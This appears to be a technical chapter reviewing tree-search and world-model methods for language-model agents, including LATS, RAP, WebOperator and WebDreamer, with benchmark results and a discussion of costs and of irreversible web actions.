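This required a person who could spot mistakes in the code. *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2026) replaced that person with automatic tests. For the Game of 24, one test checks that the numbers 6 and 4 can lead to 24, 2 and −2, and another checks that each step leaves one fewer number. When a test fails, the program sends the model the failing example and prompts it for a correction. GPT-4o needed two to six calls on average for each kind of problem. Its code solved every test problem in four of the five kinds and averaged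 93% in the fifth, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

Passing the tests does not prove that a function is sound or complete, so Cao and colleagues checked every solution separately. They also left out large problems that would need a heuristic to guide the search. Their crosswords came with a list of possible answers for each clue, which removed the part of the task that had been hard for GPT-4 in Tree of Thoughts.

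Thought of Search is better for puzzles with known rules, but it does not replace an evaluator for essays or proofs in ordinary prose, because nobody can write an exact goal test for them. The method also assumes that the program can see the whole state and that each action has one predictable result. An agent that queries a search engine or clicks a link learns the result only by taking the action.

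## Language Agent Tree Search: what changes when the search receives outside feedback

Zhou and colleagues developed Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a Monte Carlo tree search in which the agent carries out its actions and reads the results. They designed it to address a weakness they saw in Tree of Thoughts and a similar method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP). Both rely only on what the language model already knows, so neither can find a missing fact or notice a false one.

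Adding more branches doesn't solve this. Suppose a model wrongly gives Paris as a film director's birthplace. A wide tree will contain many lines of reasoning that end in Paris, and the evaluator will have no basis for scoring the others higher. The director's Wikipedia article would settle the question, but Tree of Thoughts has no step for looking it up.

### Reasoning via Planning: predicted results instead of real ones

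*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP, a method that falls between thinking and acting. The same language model serves as the agent, which proposes actions, and as the world model, which predicts the state that each action would produce. The next proposal starts from that predicted state, and no action is actually carried out.

In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the model reads a description of the stacks and an action such as "pick up the orange block", then describes how the stacks would look after that action. In a word problem, an action is a smaller question, and the predicted state includes the model's answer to it.

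The program runs Monte Carlo tree search over these predictions. Depending on the task, its reward can combine several signals:

- how probable the model considers the action;
- how often the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly;
- how likely the model is to say "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct;
- a measure written for the task, such as how many goal conditions the predicted stacks meet.

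Hao and colleagues tested RAP with LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta, on Blocksworld problems that need two, four or six steps:

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Ten chains, at least one correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |

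Repeated attempts helped little here, but search let a much weaker model outperform GPT-4's single plans. Part of the gain may come from the list of legal moves that RAP chose from in each predicted state, since the chains could propose illegal ones. On GSM8K word problems, where no such list exists, RAP's advantage was small. It solved 48.6% when it chose one solution from ten iterations, and a majority vote of ten chains solved 46.8%. Combining the answers from RAP's iterations raised its score to 51.6%.

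A language model can easily predict the result of moving a block, but not the contents of an article the agent hasn't opened. For the article, it can only reproduce what it learned in training or make something up. Repeated sampling may not expose the error, because the model can produce the same false answer every time. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe RAP as limited to tasks where the model can predict states accurately.

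*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to software tools by letting an agent rehearse its tool calls before making real ones. Rules check the format of each call, and a language model writes a plausible response and updates a description of the situation, such as how many apples are in a shopping cart. A separately prompted model judges whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the agent tries again from the same starting point with the judge's comments. Once a rehearsal succeeds, its plan is added to the prompt of an agent with the real tools.

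On BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool calls, rehearsal raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 80.0% to 85.2%. The judge correctly classified 91.3% of successful attempts from simulated responses and 96.7% from real ones, along with 87.5% of failures in both cases. Rehearsal suits tools whose effects can be predicted from their descriptions, such as one that moves a file. A simulated weather service can only return a plausible forecast, so an agent that needs the actual forecast still has to call the real service.

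### The six operations

LATS uses real responses throughout the search. Each state therefore contains the problem x, the actions so far and the observation that followed each one:

s = [x, a₁, …, aᵢ, o₁, …, oᵢ]

As in ReAct, the agent can also write a thought as one of its steps. The search repeats six operations, four of which adapt the standard steps of Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Selection: the program follows the highest UCT values down to a state with no children.
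2. Expansion: the model proposes n actions, usually five. The program carries out all of them, and each action and its observation form a new state.
3. Evaluation: the model reads each new state, including the observation, and scores it.
4. Simulation: the program continues from the most promising state, expanding and scoring at each level, until the agent submits an answer or reaches the depth limit.
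5. Backpropagation: the program updates the values on the path with the final reward.
6. Reflection: if the attempt failed, the model writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try instead. The program adds this to later prompts for both the generator and the evaluator.

The program stops when an attempt succeeds or when it has made k attempts.

LATS takes its use of reflection from Reflexion, a 2023 method by Noah Shinn and colleagues. According to *Reasoning Topology Matters* (2026), a Reflexion agent stores written reflections on its failures and uses them to improve later attempts. Reflexion works on one attempt at a time and doesn't compare alternative actions at each step. LATS adds that comparison and can resume from a promising state partway through an earlier attempt.

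LATS takes each action before evaluating it. An evaluator given only the proposal to search for an article can judge only whether the search sounds sensible. The LATS evaluator also receives the search results, so it can give a low score to a sensible search that found nothing useful. The disadvantage is that the program must take all n actions before it can compare them. With Wikipedia searches this takes only time and computation, but it would be a serious problem with actions that cannot be undone.

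### How LATS scores a state

The score has two parts:

V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

LM(s) is the model's own score for the state, a number from 1 to 10 that it is prompted to give after analyzing the steps so far. SC(s) is a self-consistency score, based on the idea that an action is more likely to be right if the model generates it repeatedly from the same state. The weight λ was 0.5 for question answering and the Game of 24, and 0.8 for programming and shopping.

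Suppose both parts run from 0 to 1. If three of five samples propose the same search and the model scores the resulting state at 0.8, then with λ = 0.5 the value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If the search returns nothing useful and the model scores the state at only 0.2, the value falls to 0.4. A useless search that was proposed often keeps some of its score because SC depends on how often the model proposed the action, regardless of the observation.

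The search relied mainly on the model's score. When Zhou and colleagues removed it in their question-answering test, accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.37, because the search then had little to guide it before the end of an attempt. Removing self-consistency on the Game of 24 lowered the success rate from 0.44 to 0.40, a difference of two puzzles out of 50.

### One question through the search

The following made-up example shows a search for the answer to "Where was the director of the 2002 film *Solaris* born?" The question takes two lookups, one to identify the director and one to find the birthplace. Identical proposals share one state to keep the tree small.

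```
Where was the director of the 2002 film Solaris born?
├── search "Solaris film"           proposed 4 times in 5    LM = 0.7    V = 0.75
│   │   result: article on the 1972 film by Andrei Tarkovsky
│   └── search "Andrei Tarkovsky"
│       │   result: born in Zavrazhye
│       └── answer "Zavrazhye"      wrong, reward 0
└── search "Solaris (2002 film)"    proposed once in 5       LM = 0.9    V = 0.55
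    │   result: article on the 2002 film by Steven Soderbergh
    └── search "Steven Soderbergh"
        │   result: born in Atlanta
        └── answer "Atlanta"        right, reward 1
```

The model rates the second article higher, but the first search has a higher total because the model proposed it four times. The program follows that branch, and the agent gives the wrong answer, "Zavrazhye".

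If the initial score counts as one visit, backpropagation lowers the first branch's value to (0.75 + 0) / 2, or about 0.38. With w = 1 and two visits to the root, its UCT value is now about 0.96. The other branch scores about 1.38, so the program explores that branch next.

Meanwhile, the model writes a reflection, perhaps noting that it looked up the 1972 film and should check the year. The prompt includes this reflection when the agent continues from the 2002 film, and it should also lead the evaluator to score other states about Tarkovsky lower. The agent finds Soderbergh's birthplace, answers "Atlanta", and the search ends.

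Everything the agent read on the first branch was true. Wikipedia supplied the missing facts, but the agent discovered its mistake only because the environment marked the answer wrong.

### HotpotQA with and without Wikipedia

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. The agent could search for an article, look for a word within it, or submit an answer. The search methods had up to 50 attempts per question. The table gives the share of answers that matched the correct wording:

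| Method | Without tools | With Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, or ReAct with the tool | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Many samples (a majority vote, or the best ReAct attempt) | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Reflexion | – | 0.51 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| RAP | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LATS | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LATS, without tools first and then with Wikipedia | – | 0.71 |

Access to Wikipedia made Tree of Thoughts and RAP perform worse, and barely helped LATS until Wikipedia was combined with an attempt to answer from memory. Zhou and colleagues conclude that acting is harder than reasoning from memory, and that adapting search algorithms to it takes more than a new prompt.

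One likely reason is that the tool makes each attempt longer. Without it, an attempt is a short chain of thought that ends in a guess, and GPT-3.5 retains enough of Wikipedia from training to guess many answers correctly. An agent using the tool has to find the right articles, and a search returns only the first five sentences of an article. The agent may open the wrong page, miss a fact further down, or reach the limit of six or seven steps without giving an answer.

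The test also rewarded guessing. An oracle reported whether each submitted answer was right, so an agent could keep trying until it succeeded. If the question is which of two magazines is older, an agent that guesses wrong the first time is certain to be right the second time. This may explain much of the gap between a single chain, which scored 0.34, and the searches without tools, which scored 0.55 to 0.62.

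In real use, an agent could read Wikipedia but would have no such oracle. It would not know that "Zavrazhye" was wrong, so it would have no reason to try another branch. The version that scored 0.71 depends on the oracle even more, because it turns to Wikipedia only after its answers from memory have failed. Zhou and colleagues chose this setup to measure how well each method uses good feedback. The scores measure that, but they don't predict how often LATS would be right without an oracle.

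The paper's results are also inconsistent. The main table gives Tree of Thoughts with Wikipedia a score of 0.39 at a budget of 50 attempts. Two other tables give it 0.49 at that budget, and one of them gives 0.39 for 30 attempts, so the main table may contain the figure for the smaller budget. LATS scores 0.63 in some tables and 0.61 in another. At 50 attempts each, its lead over Tree of Thoughts is probably 12 to 14 points rather than 24.

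With 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. If 0.49 is right, Tree of Thoughts and RAP each answered six fewer questions correctly with the tool, which could be chance. Without tools, the two-point lead of LATS over RAP is not evidence by itself that LATS is better. Its lead over Reflexion with Wikipedia is more convincing because a further test supports it. When LATS proposed only one action per step, it couldn't compare alternatives and scored 0.48, about the same as Reflexion. With three, five and ten proposals, it scored 0.58, 0.63 and 0.65. Some of this gain comes from the extra model calls that more proposals require.

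Zhou and colleagues also replaced the method's search algorithm with a depth-first search that prunes low-scoring branches, which lowered accuracy from 0.63 to 0.42. Removing reflection instead lowered it only to 0.58. Reflexion had improved on ReAct by 19 points, so reflection and search seem to correct many of the same wrong answers.

### Programming with tests

The programming experiments are better evidence for outside feedback because the search didn't need the correct answer. The model first wrote a few tests for each problem. The search program then ran every candidate solution on those tests and gave the model the results, including any error messages. Only the final choice was run on the benchmark's own tests.

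Each action in this version is a complete program, so the search revises whole solutions instead of building one line by line. The share of tests passed serves as the reward, and there is no simulation. The search ran for eight iterations with five new programs in each. The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT-3.5 solved on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and on 397 problems from a similar set, MBPP:

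| Method | Search? | Sees test results? | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | no | no | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| Tree of Thoughts | yes | no | 54.4 | 65.8 |
| RAP | yes | no | 63.1 | 71.4 |
| ReAct | no | yes | 56.9 | 67.0 |
| Reflexion | no | yes | 68.1 | 70.0 |
| LATS | yes | yes | 83.8 | 81.1 |

On HumanEval, search and feedback each improved on chain of thought, and combining them helped more than either alone. RAP, which uses search, gained about 16 points; Reflexion, which uses feedback, gained about 21; and LATS, which uses both, gained about 37, roughly the sum. The methods also differ in other ways, so these gains don't cleanly separate the two effects, but they fit the view that feedback and search solve different problems. Test results show when a program is wrong, and search keeps alternatives available when a revision fails.

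A stronger model left less room for improvement. GPT-4 solved 80.1% of HumanEval with a plain prompt, 91.0% with Reflexion and 92.7% with LATS. LATS solved about three more problems than Reflexion.

### Shopping on a simulated website

WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent receives an instruction such as to buy a three-ounce bottle of citrus deodorant for under $50. It can search, open product pages, choose options and buy. The score measures how many of the requested attributes the purchase has, and a purchase succeeds only if it has all of them. Zhou and colleagues used 50 instructions and allowed 30 attempts at each:

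| Method | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 53.8 | 28% |
| Best of 30 ReAct attempts | 59.1 | 32% |
| Reflexion | 64.2 | 35% |
| LATS | 75.9 | 38% |
| A model trained for the task | 67.5 | 45% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

LATS raised the average score by 22 points over ReAct, but it raised the success rate by only 10 points, or five more of the 50 instructions. It often found a product that was closer to the request but still not exactly right. The trained model had a lower average score than LATS but a higher success rate.

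Reflection was less useful here than on HotpotQA. Zhou and colleagues found that the model's reflections were often generic, so Reflexion kept repeating similar attempts. LATS could escape this repetition by comparing several actions at each step.

The feedback was again unusually good. WebShop scores each purchase against the requested attributes after the agent buys something, so LATS could make up to 30 purchases and learn from each, whereas a real shop would charge for all of them.

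### What LATS costs and requires

Zhou and colleagues name two main limits. LATS takes more computation than ReAct or Reflexion, and it needs an environment where the agent can return to earlier states. They recommend it for difficult tasks such as programming, or when accuracy matters more than efficiency.

Successful HotpotQA searches averaged about 173,000 tokens with LATS, 177,000 with RAP and 210,000 with Tree of Thoughts. Failed searches, which use the full search budget, are left out. Zhou and colleagues expect that including them would favour LATS because it fails less often. Still, 173,000 tokens is a lot for a question that two Wikipedia lookups can often answer.

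### Does structure still help when every step can look up facts?

Oracle feedback makes it hard to tell how much the tree itself contributed to LATS's results. *Grounding LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Amayuelas, Sain and colleagues, 2025) compared chains, trees and graphs that all had access to the same facts, without an oracle to mark answers during the search.

The facts came from knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as triples such as (Earth, orbits, Sun). Amayuelas and colleagues used questions about seven such graphs from the GRBench benchmark, covering scientific papers, books and healthcare. After each thought, the system retrieves facts in one of two ways. In the agent version, the model chooses whether to find an entry, read one of its properties, list its neighbours or count them. In automatic exploration, the program extracts names from the model's latest thought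 and follows their links in the database, and the model discards irrelevant results.

The chain takes up to ten steps. The tree generates three continuations from each state and keeps the three most promising states on each level. The graph also merges pairs of branches. The next table averages the published results for the agent version over the seven knowledge graphs. For the trees in these results, the model chose which states to keep by comparing them directly. The scores are Rouge-L, which compares the word order of an answer with that of the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

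| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the facts | 9.3 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Chain with access | 21.3 | 45.5 | 40.0 |
| Tree with access | 38.4 | 57.5 | 60.6 |

For the two larger models, access to the facts made the biggest difference, and tree search then added 12 to 21 points. Without that access, making the model larger barely helped, which supports Zhou and colleagues' claim that reasoning cannot make up for missing knowledge.

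Amayuelas and colleagues report that the tree improved on the chain by 54.74% in the agent version and by 11.74% with automatic exploration. These are relative gains, and the agent figure is high largely because the smallest model did badly with the chain. For the 70B model, the gain in the table is about 27%. Going from one branch to two gave the largest improvement, with a slight upward trend after that.

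Part of the benefit probably comes from extra computation, as the researchers acknowledge. A tree that extends three states in three ways generates nine thoughts per level, while a chain generates one. The researchers did not compare the tree with a vote among several chains that had the same access, so the results show that extra branches help, but not that a tree is the best way to use them.

Graph of Thoughts did no better than the tree. They tested it on two of the seven knowledge graphs because it took longer to run. With the 70B model in the agent version, the results depended on how the model chose which states to keep:

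| | Healthcare | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, states compared directly | 40.3 | 64.5 |
| Graph, states compared directly | 40.7 | 65.6 |
| Tree, states scored separately | 38.5 | 64.4 |
| Graph, states scored separately | 30.9 | 56.6 |

Merging made no real difference at best, and with separate scores it did harm. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the models struggled to combine facts from different branches. GPT-3.5 also often failed to merge sorted lists, but an exact error count made it possible to pick out a good result. No such count exists for a merged line of reasoning about diseases or scientific papers.

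*Reasoning Topology Matters* compares reasoning structures without tools, on the grounds that tool use is "orthogonal to reasoning topology". A developer can add tool calls to any structure, but in these results a tree helped much more when the model chose its own lookups than when a program explored automatically. A test without tools may therefore not predict which structure works best with them.

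### Knowledge Graph of Thoughts: a graph of facts

A system can also use a graph to store what it has learned rather than to arrange its reasoning. *Affordable AI Assistants with Knowledge Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that builds a knowledge graph while it works. The name resembles Graph of Thoughts, and the two teams overlap, but the new system doesn't search over alternative solutions.

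One example question is about a virtual-reality video narrated by the actor who played Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings*. The agent adds Gollum to the graph, links him to Andy Serkis, and then searches for videos that Serkis narrated. After each round, the model votes several times on whether the graph contains enough to answer the question. If it doesn't, the model decides what is missing and calls another tool, such as a web browser, a transcription tool or a Python interpreter. If the graph contains enough, the model either writes a query to extract the answer or reads the whole graph.

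Besta and colleagues tested this on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants that involves web pages, files and images. With GPT-4o mini, it solved up to nine more tasks than Hugging Face Agents using the same model, a 29% improvement. It also cost 42% to 62% less. An idealised combination of runs from all the variants solved 71 tasks, but a real user would need a way to tell which variant's answer was right.

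The graph seems to account for much of the gain, because the same system solved about half as many tasks without it. Storing facts as triples probably helps a small model because it no longer has to find them in long web pages. If the model extracts a wrong fact, the mistake can stay in the graph, although the system can remove entries later.

The advantage did not hold for every model. Some sizes of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, did better with no framework than with either Knowledge Graph of Thoughts or Hugging Face Agents.

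### Searching within a fixed budget

For agents, a fair comparison has to count tool calls as well as text. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, set limits on both and compared a tree search with parallel sampling, which runs several separate attempts. Like LATS, their method scores each state after the observation arrives. It doesn't ask how good the state is overall, because models tend to be overconfident about that. It asks how much the latest action added:

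V(new) = Φ(V(parent) + Δ)

Δ is the model's estimate of the progress, and Φ keeps the result within a fixed range. If an action added nothing, the program prompts the model to try something different. If the action helped, the program continues on that branch and prompts the model for an answer once the value passes a threshold.

The program searches less widely as its budget runs down. The chance of choosing a state with value V is proportional to V^(1/r), where r is the fraction left of the token or tool-call budget, whichever is closer to running out. Suppose two states have values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget, the program picks the better one 67% of the time. With a quarter left, it does so 94% of the time, because 0.8⁴ is 16 times as large as 0.4⁴. UCT doesn't adjust for the remaining budget, so it may still be exploring weak branches when the budget runs out.

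Li and colleagues report that the search beat parallel sampling on four sets of questions that need several lookups, using two families of models. With a small token budget, it did better than parallel sampling with four times as much. This is stronger evidence for tree search with tools than the HotpotQA results for LATS, because the comparison takes the budget into account. But the budget counts only the tokens the model writes, and a tree search also has to reread the earlier steps whenever it scores or extends a state, which can take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues also prove that the search will very probably reach an answer within a certain budget, but not that the answer will be right.

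Trees can also save tool calls during training. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes each state a complete step, with a thought, an action and an observation. Attempts that begin the same way can share those steps, so the same budget produces more attempts to learn from. But these attempts are less varied, because they also share any early mistake.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) tests a newer version on four sets of multi-step questions, including HotpotQA. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 38.3% accuracy. That was 6.5 points above GRPO, a standard training method without a tree, but only 0.7 points above the strongest competing method. On questions that need a single lookup, the gain over GRPO was only 3.8 points. A smaller gain there would be expected if the tree mainly helps the model learn which of several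 steps led to the answer.

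## Tree search on websites: resets, replays and actions that cannot be undone

Lookups in an encyclopedia or a database leave no trace, but on most websites an agent can also buy, post and delete things.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) divides a website's state into two parts. The temporary part includes the scroll position, open tabs and half-filled forms, which the agent can usually restore. The persistent part includes cookies and the records on the website's server. The agent sees only what the current page displays of those records, and a single click can change them permanently.

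Tree search on websites is hard for two more reasons. In the Game of 24, a program can list every legal move, but a web page may have hundreds of links and buttons, and text boxes accept any text. Pages also change between visits, as stock runs out, users post comments and advertisements rotate.

Most experiments therefore use copies of websites that the researchers host themselves. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on three sites, and the agent has to understand images to solve them. People complete 78% of the tasks in WebArena and 89% of those in VisualWebArena.

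### Best-first search over web pages

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, ran a best-first search on these copies. The search carries out its actions on the site, as LATS does, but it has no random simulations and no written reflections. It works like this:

1. The program takes the state with the highest priority from its list and goes to that page.
2. GPT-4o reads the task and the screenshots so far, and judges whether the agent has finished (1 point), is on the way (0.5) or has failed (0). The program asks 20 times and averages the answers.
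3. If the average reaches a set threshold, or if the program has now scored 20 states, it returns to the best page it has found and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, if the path is shorter than five actions, the agent's model writes 20 proposals for the next action. The program keeps the five most frequent ones and adds the states they lead to to the list.
5. The program goes back to the first step.

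If 2 of the 20 judgments are "finished", 14 are "on the way" and 4 are "failed", the state scores (2 + 7) / 20 = 0.45.

Each new state joins the list with its parent's score, and the program computes the state's own score only when it reaches the front. Koh and colleagues chose this because scoring all five new states at once would take more backtracking, which is slow on these sites. But the five states start out tied, so the program has to visit a bad one to find out that it is bad.

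In one task, the agent had to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without tree search, it added the first, returned to the home page and lost track of the task. With tree search, it also made some mistakes, but it backtracked, searched the shop for the second product and added it.

### Results and what drove them

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by agents that could take at most five actions:

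| Model | Benchmark | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | VisualWebArena | 18.9 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o | WebArena | 15.0 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | VisualWebArena | 7.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | WebArena | 7.6 | 10.1 |

For GPT-4o, these are relative gains of about 40% and 28%. The limit of five actions applies only to the path the agent finally follows, and the search tries many more. A longer path without search did not help much, as GPT-4o completed only 19.8% of the VisualWebArena tasks when it could take 30 actions.

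Koh and colleagues then varied the search settings on 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks. GPT-4o completed 24.5% of these without search, 32.0% when the program could score five states, and 37.0% when it could score 20. Looking one step ahead with five candidates gave 32.0%, looking two steps ahead gave 35.0%, and looking five steps ahead gave 37.0%. As in the Game of 24, much of the gain came from comparing a few options before choosing one.

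The evaluator mattered just as much:

| Evaluator | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, asked once | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, a smaller open model, asked 20 times | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, asked 5 times | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, asked 20 times | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own test of success | 43.5% |

The benchmark's test is an oracle that gives credit only for finished tasks, yet it still beat GPT-4o by 6.5 points, so better judgment of when a task is complete would have helped a lot.

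Re-ranking complete attempts did less well, leveling off at about 30% after seven attempts. The fair comparison at roughly equal compute, though, is with the search that scored five states, which reached 32.0%. On 200 tasks, a lead of a few points could be chance.

Later agents have surpassed these scores. By December 2025, Dihan and colleagues had reached 54.6% on WebArena with GPT-4o, still well below the human rate. Much of the progress in between did not need tree search. AgentOccam had already reached 43.1% by presenting each page to the model in a better way. Newer models also start from a higher baseline. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues found in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* (2026) that the open model Qwen3.8-27B completed 65.7% of the desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark without search.

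### Resetting the site and replaying the path

To return to an earlier page, Koh and colleagues' program resets the website and repeats the actions that first led there. The browser's back button would be quicker, but it can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

Suppose a search for a path of at most five actions visits 20 states at an average depth of three actions, resetting before each visit. That takes 20 resets and 60 actions, plus up to five more actions to return to the best page at the end. The search will need fewer resets and actions if it finds a high-scoring page early, and more if it carries out all five proposals at every page before choosing among them.

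In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the tree search with an agent without search on VisualWebArena. The tree search took 10 to 14 steps per task, depending on the site, while the agent without search took 3 to 5. The tree search also took about ten times as long. On the classified ads site, it averaged 749 seconds per task, compared with 68 for the agent without search.

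On a live website, the bigger problem is that replaying an action repeats its effects. Suppose the second action on a path places an order, and the search visits the confirmation page and then five pages that follow from it. The agent has to place the order each time it visits one of these pages, so it places six orders. On a test copy this does no harm, because each reset restores the shop's database and deletes the previous order. A customer of a real shop can't reset its database and would have to pay for all six. In a mailbox, the same search would send a message six times.

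Gu and colleagues could therefore compare their method with tree search only on the test copies. Koh and colleagues accept that real use would require keeping destructive actions out of the search, perhaps with a classifier that recognises them or a list of forbidden pages. This works for browsing, but an agent asked to place an order has to take the forbidden action at some point, and it can't try it out first.

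### Three conditions for search

Koh and colleagues' method needs three conditions, and a test copy meets all of them at once, which makes them easy to confuse. On other systems, any one of them can fail while the other two hold:

| Condition | Example of a failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The program can restore earlier states | A live news feed has moved on by the time the agent returns | Save the whole environment, or jump back to a page by its address |
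| Trials have no lasting side effects | The agent restores its computer to an earlier state, but the email it sent has already arrived | Postpone such actions, or predict their results instead of taking them |
| The same action gives the same result | A shop puts different products on its home page at each visit | Compare each replayed page with a stored copy |

The third condition matters because a replay repeats the agent's clicks, which may no longer have the same effect. If the agent clicked on the third product in a list and the order has changed, the same click opens another product. The evaluator has then scored a page that the agent can't get back to. Even if each action has a 95% chance of leading to the same page as before, replaying three actions leads to the right page only about 86% of the time.

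### WebOperator: finding the point of no return

WebOperator, built by Dihan and colleagues, has a separate remedy for each condition. It is also a best-first search, but it scores actions before taking them. GPT-4o writes a checklist of subgoals for the task, then estimates how far each proposed action would advance them. This avoids trying every candidate on the site, but the evaluator scores each action from the proposal alone, whereas the evaluator in LATS could also use the result.

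To restore an earlier state, WebOperator opens a second browser tab, loads the nearest page on the path that it can reach directly by URL, and replays only the remaining steps, such as scrolling or filling in a form. Before each step, it checks that the button or field it needs is still there and that the surrounding part of the page matches the stored copy. If not, it closes the tab and picks a different action. These measures deal with the first and third conditions, but they do not prevent side effects, because both tabs use the same account on the same server.

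WebOperator has two checks for side effects. The first applies simple rules before each action. Clicking a button or pressing Enter counts as potentially destructive, while links, scrolling, and buttons with labels such as "search" or "back" count as safe. The program generally tries safe actions first.

The second check takes place after the action and looks at what the browser sent to the server. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something. If the program finds such a change, it discards all earlier states and makes the current page the new root of the tree:

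```
before:   home ── product ── cart ── [place order]
            └──── other product

after:    order confirmation   (new root)
            ├──── next action
            └──── next action
```

After the order changes the site, the program stops treating the old pages as places it can return to. This prevents the agent from reasoning from a false record. The program doesn't try to undo the order, so this doesn't help a user who did not want it.

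Only about 37% of the actions that the first check flagged were destructive according to the second. The second check can also be wrong, since some websites use POST for ordinary searches. It also always comes too late to prevent the damage. If both checks miss a purchase, a later replay could repeat it.

With a budget of 20 steps per task, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 42.7% for 10 steps and 24.4% for 5. Two earlier tree searches with GPT-4o, Branch-and-Browse and WebPilot, had reached 35.8% and 37.2%. But ScribeAgent, which does not use tree search, had already reached 53.0%. To find out what the tree contributed, Dihan and colleagues added the parts of WebOperator one at a time on a subset of 155 tasks:

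| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One proposal per step | 47.7% |
| … with impossible actions removed | 53.5% |
| Several varied proposals per step, no tree | 54.8% |
| … with basic tree search | 51.6% |
| … with handling of destructive actions and jumps to page addresses | 51.6% |
| … with rules for which type of action to try next | 58.7% |
| … with replays checked in a second tab | 60.0% |

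The agent did slightly worse with basic tree search, solving five fewer tasks. The complete system solved eight more tasks than the best version without a tree. Most of the improvement came from rules for when to try safe actions, destructive actions and final answers. Removing impossible actions, such as clicking a disabled button, helped about as much and needed no search.

Handling destructive actions did not raise the success rate, but it can still be useful. The benchmark tests whether the agent achieved the goal, and may not detect an unwanted change elsewhere on the site.

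Dihan and colleagues also describe how WebOperator fails. It sometimes ends the search too early with a wrong answer, or takes a destructive action that rules out the correct solution and can't be undone. On the copy of Reddit, filling in the address field of a new post caused a server error, but the error appeared only after the agent had also filled in the title and text and submitted the post. The agent could not tell which step had caused the error and kept trying the same thing. On pages that change constantly, every replay may fail its check, which leaves the agent following a single path without searching.

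WebOperator scored 63.6% on 129 tasks on live websites, compared with 48.8% for AgentOccam. This shows that WebOperator's backtracking can work outside test copies of websites. However, many of the tasks were on sites such as arXiv, Google Search and Wolfram Alpha, where an agent mostly looks things up and has little chance to do lasting damage.

### WebDreamer: imagining the result

Gu and colleagues avoid real trials altogether. Their system, WebDreamer, uses a language model as a world model for websites, as RAP did for stacks of blocks. At each page, GPT-4o proposes several actions and removes the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, it describes in a few sentences how the page would change. It then scores each imagined result as complete, on track or wrong, and the program averages several such scores. The agent takes only the action with the highest average on the real website,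 then reads the resulting page and starts again.

In one example, the agent is shopping for a computer disk and can click on "Office Products", click on "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. GPT-4o predicts the page that would follow each action, and a likely next step from there. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks on it. It never tries the other two actions, so they change nothing on the site and it has no earlier page to restore.

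| | No planning | WebDreamer | Tree search on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks on live sites | 26.0% | 37.0% | – |
| Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks on live sites | 20.2% | 25.0% | – |
| Time per shopping task on VisualWebArena | 88 s | 179 s | 786 s |

On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer completed six fewer tasks than the real search and took about a quarter of the time. It also worked on live sites, although the gain on Mind2Web-Live was only five tasks. Choosing among the proposed actions without imagining their results gave a much smaller improvement, so the predictions seem to have helped.

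Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller world model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million recorded changes to web pages. With it, WebDreamer completed 21.9% of the VisualWebArena tasks and came within two points of GPT-4o on both sets of live tasks. *DynaWeb* (2026) uses a similar model during training to predict how pages will change, so that an agent can practise on imagined websites.

### What a world model cannot predict

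An agent that imagines the result of an action doesn't need to restore states and causes no side effects during the search, but it depends on the accuracy of its predictions. If the task is to find the cheapest red Toyota for under $2,000, a model can predict that sorting by price will put the cheapest car first. But it has no information about which cars are for sale, so any particular car on the imagined page is made up. Search over text alone has the same weakness, since a model that lacks a director's birthplace can only produce more guesses. WebDreamer limits the effect of wrong predictions by reading the real page after every action it takes.

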